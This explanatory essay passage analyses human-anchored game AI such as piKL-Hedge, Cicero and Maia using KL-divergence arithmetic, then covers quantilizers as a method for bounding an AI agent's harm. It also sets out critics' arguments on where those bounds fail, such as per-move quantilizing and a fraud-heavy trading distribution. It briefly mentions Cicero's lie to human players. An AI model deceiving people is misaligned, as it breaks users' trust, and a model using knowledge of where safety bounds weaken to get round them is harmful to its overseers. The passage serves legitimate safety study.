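The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Compare a player who follows the human anchor τ with a program that follows π, both against the same opponent. The opponent's moves have the same probabilities in both cases and cancel out. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of a game is therefore a sum over the player's own moves, and averaging over the program's games gives

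total divergence = expected sum of D( π ‖ τ ) over the positions where the program moves.

Sorting the games into wins and losses discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence. Ignoring draws, if the human policy wins a share h of its games and the program wins a share w, the total divergence must be at least

w · ln( w / h ) + (1 − w) · ln( (1 − w) / (1 − h) ).

The same formula holds for any other outcome of a game, such as winning within 20 moves.

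| How often human play gets the outcome | How often the program gets it | Minimum total divergence (nats) | Average per move over 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 58% | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 100% | 4.6 | 0.12 |

These are small departures. Suppose one position decides a game, and people find the winning move there half the time. A program that finds it 90 percent of the time departs by 0.37 nats there and can play the other 39 moves exactly as people do. A program can also spread its departures over many moves. Changing a 60–40 preference between two moves to 75–25 is a departure of 0.05 nats and keeps the same move most likely. A program could do that 40 times, for a total of 2 nats, without changing its move-matching accuracy.

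Models of human play are not precise enough to detect differences of this size. In Jacob and colleagues' chess experiment, search lowered the cross-entropy on 1900-rated players' moves by 0.022 nats per move, so the network without search must have been at least that far from real human play. That is more than twice the 0.009 nats that can separate an even player from one who wins nine games in ten.

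A program could reach the minimum if its own moves settled the result and it knew exactly how each one changed its chances. Let W be its chance of winning if it plays like a human from now on, and W(a) the same chance after move a. To win every game, it would play

π(a) = τ(a) · W(a) / W.

This rule never allows a move that gives up the last chance of winning, yet it stays close to human play in ordinary positions. If the values in the three-move example are winning chances, the rule changes the probabilities from 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 to 0.57, 0.36 and 0.07, a divergence of less than 0.004 nats. It departs much further from human play when a natural move would lose the game.

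Real programs need to depart further from human play to get the same result, because they only estimate W and, in most games, the result also depends on the opponent's moves, whose probabilities the program can't change. The formula gives the minimum divergence that a result requires, but a program that diverges that much may still fall far short of the result.

The minimum divergence rises only logarithmically as the outcome becomes rarer in human play. If their ratings are taken literally, AlphaGo Zero's network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. A policy anchored to that network would need a total divergence of at least 5.4 nats to win half of those games, which averages 0.05 nats per move in a Go game where each side makes 100 moves. The piKL-Hedge closeness theorem doesn't rule out such results either, because it limits the divergence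 on a single turn and its loose bound grows with every turn played.

Some of the experiments fit this reading. For example, Allie's fixed and adaptive searches matched human moves equally well but differed widely in strength against the best players.

piKL-Hedge's poor result at λ = 0.1 is the main evidence on the other side. A likely explanation is that one turn's orders in Diplomacy seldom change the expected result by much, so few departures are worth a price that high. A heavy penalty can therefore make a program weak. That differs from saying that any program whose moves look that human must be weak, and the arithmetic gives no support to the stronger claim.

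### What else holds these programs back

A program needs accurate values to identify which departures from human moves are worth making, but many of these systems learned their values from human games, including the blunders. A copy of Cicero with values learned this way scored about 6 points lower against ordinary Ciceros, so better values can add strength under the same penalty for departing from human moves. KataGo and Matilda take their values from a superhuman engine, but nobody has published a test of either program's strength against people.

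Short lookahead is another limit, especially in Diplomacy, where the search covers a single turn. The search will choose a plan that loses a supply center now and gains three two years later only if the value network rates the intermediate position highly.

Searching deeper may improve a program's strength more than its resemblance to human players. For *Matilda*, Carlson had Stockfish search a sample of positions to depth 21 instead of 14. The gain in predicting human moves increased by only 0.02 percentage points for players rated 2800 to 3000, and by 1.9 points for those above 3000. People evidently don't see most of what the deeper search finds. A program trying to win could still use those findings, but the published experiments with human-anchored search did not test how much stronger it becomes with much longer searches.

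The list of candidate moves limits play more strictly than λ does, because an action outside the list has probability zero however small λ becomes. piKL-Hedge gets all its candidates from an imitation policy, so they may leave out a strong action that people rarely find.

Tree search has no explicit list of candidate moves, but a short search can exclude moves in much the same way. With c at 2, a move that the human model gives a probability of 0.1 percent gets an exploration bonus of at most 0.014 during 50 simulations, on a scale where values run from −1 to 1. The search will seldom try such a move, so it will usually miss the move even if it wins. Closeness to human play does limit strength in this case. A designer can loosen this restriction without lowering the penalty, for instance by letting a self-play network propose some of the candidates, as Cicero's developers did.

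### Quantilizers

A KL penalty limits how far a policy departs from human play on average. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method with a stricter limit in a paper for a 2016 workshop and called an agent that uses it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the problem she had in mind: an agent may pursue a goal that leaves out something its operators care about, such as making money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

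A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers regard as acceptable, such as what people do. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a share q of the total probability, and picks among those at random in their original proportions. At q = 1 this is plain imitation, and as q approaches zero, the agent always picks the action it estimates to be best among those people ever take.

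No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the human distribution. For any harm that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the human distribution.

When q is 10 percent, the agent does at most ten times as much harm on average as people do. This holds even for kinds of harm the designers never thought of and even if the value estimates are wrong. No other policy with the same cap on each action's probability has a higher estimated value, because the quantilizer raises the probabilities of the best actions to the cap before it includes any others.

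In the three-move position, the best 10 percent of the human distribution is made up of the sacrifice's entire 5 percent and 5 percentage points of the pawn push's share. A quantilizer with q at 10 percent therefore plays each move half the time. If the search mistakenly values the sacrifice at 1.00 instead of 0.70, the quantilizer still plays it half the time, because the ranking of the moves has not changed. The KL-regularized policy at λ = 0.1 plays it 86 percent of the time, up from 24 percent.

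Quantilizers and KL limits differ most on rare outcomes. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most ln(1/q), so one with q at 13.5 percent stays within 2 nats. It can raise the probability of an outcome that people reach 1 percent of the time to at most 7.4 percent, while a KL limit of 2 nats alone would allow 58 percent. For an outcome that people reach once in a million times, the quantilizer's maximum is about 7 in a million, while the KL limit would allow 18 percent. (These figures are also the author's arithmetic.) KL divergence averages the logarithms of probability ratios, so one very large ratio can fit within a modest total.

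But the quantilizer's guarantee also weakens if the agent quantilizes each move separately. An agent that keeps the better half of the human distribution on each of 40 moves can make a particular game 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely. To keep the factor at two for the whole game, it would have to select among complete strategies, which is much harder than ranking the moves in one position.

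### Are designs bounded by imitation safer?

The argument for such designs is that people seldom cause disasters in ordinary work, so an agent that mostly does what people do should seldom cause one either. *explained simply quantilizers* describes the method as giving up some capability for safety, since the agent chooses from many mild actions and very few extreme ones. Designers can adjust the share q to suit the risk they will accept. They also don't need to list every possible harm, as they would if a maximizer's goal had to rule them all out.

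Critics reply that the bound comes from weak selection and has little to do with human behavior being especially safe. Picking from the best 1/1,024 of a distribution is roughly like taking the best of a thousand samples, a choice that 10 bits can specify. They argue that a perfect optimizer restricted to strategies that fit in 10 bits would do about as well, and few people would consider it safe just because its output was short.

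The bound is also weakest where such an agent would be most useful. Suppose people achieve some valuable result once in a million attempts and a designer wants the agent to achieve it half the time. Then q can be no larger than two in a million, and the guarantee only limits harm to 500,000 times the human rate. The method can also fail at moderate values of q. If the traders with the highest recorded profits were mostly committing fraud, the best 1 percent of trading behavior would be mostly fraud. The expected harm would stay within 100 times the human average, which might still be far too much.

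The anchor in a game-playing system is a learned model of people, and it sometimes gives probability to moves that no person would make. It also reproduces human faults, such as Cicero's lie about a girlfriend. Experiments on Maia-2 indicate that a program that plays like a weak human may retain much stronger abilities, so limits on its usual moves don't limit what it could do with a different input.

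The critics' points are weaker against modest uses, and the title of Taylor's paper recommends quantilizers only "for limited optimization". If people achieve a result 8 percent of the time, an agent with q at 10 percent could achieve it up to 80 percent of the time, while its expected harm would be at most ten times the human level. Whether that much harm is acceptable depends on how much harm people do at the task. This hardly matters for a chess opponent, but for an agent trading stocks, the answer would depend on how often human traders cause a crash.
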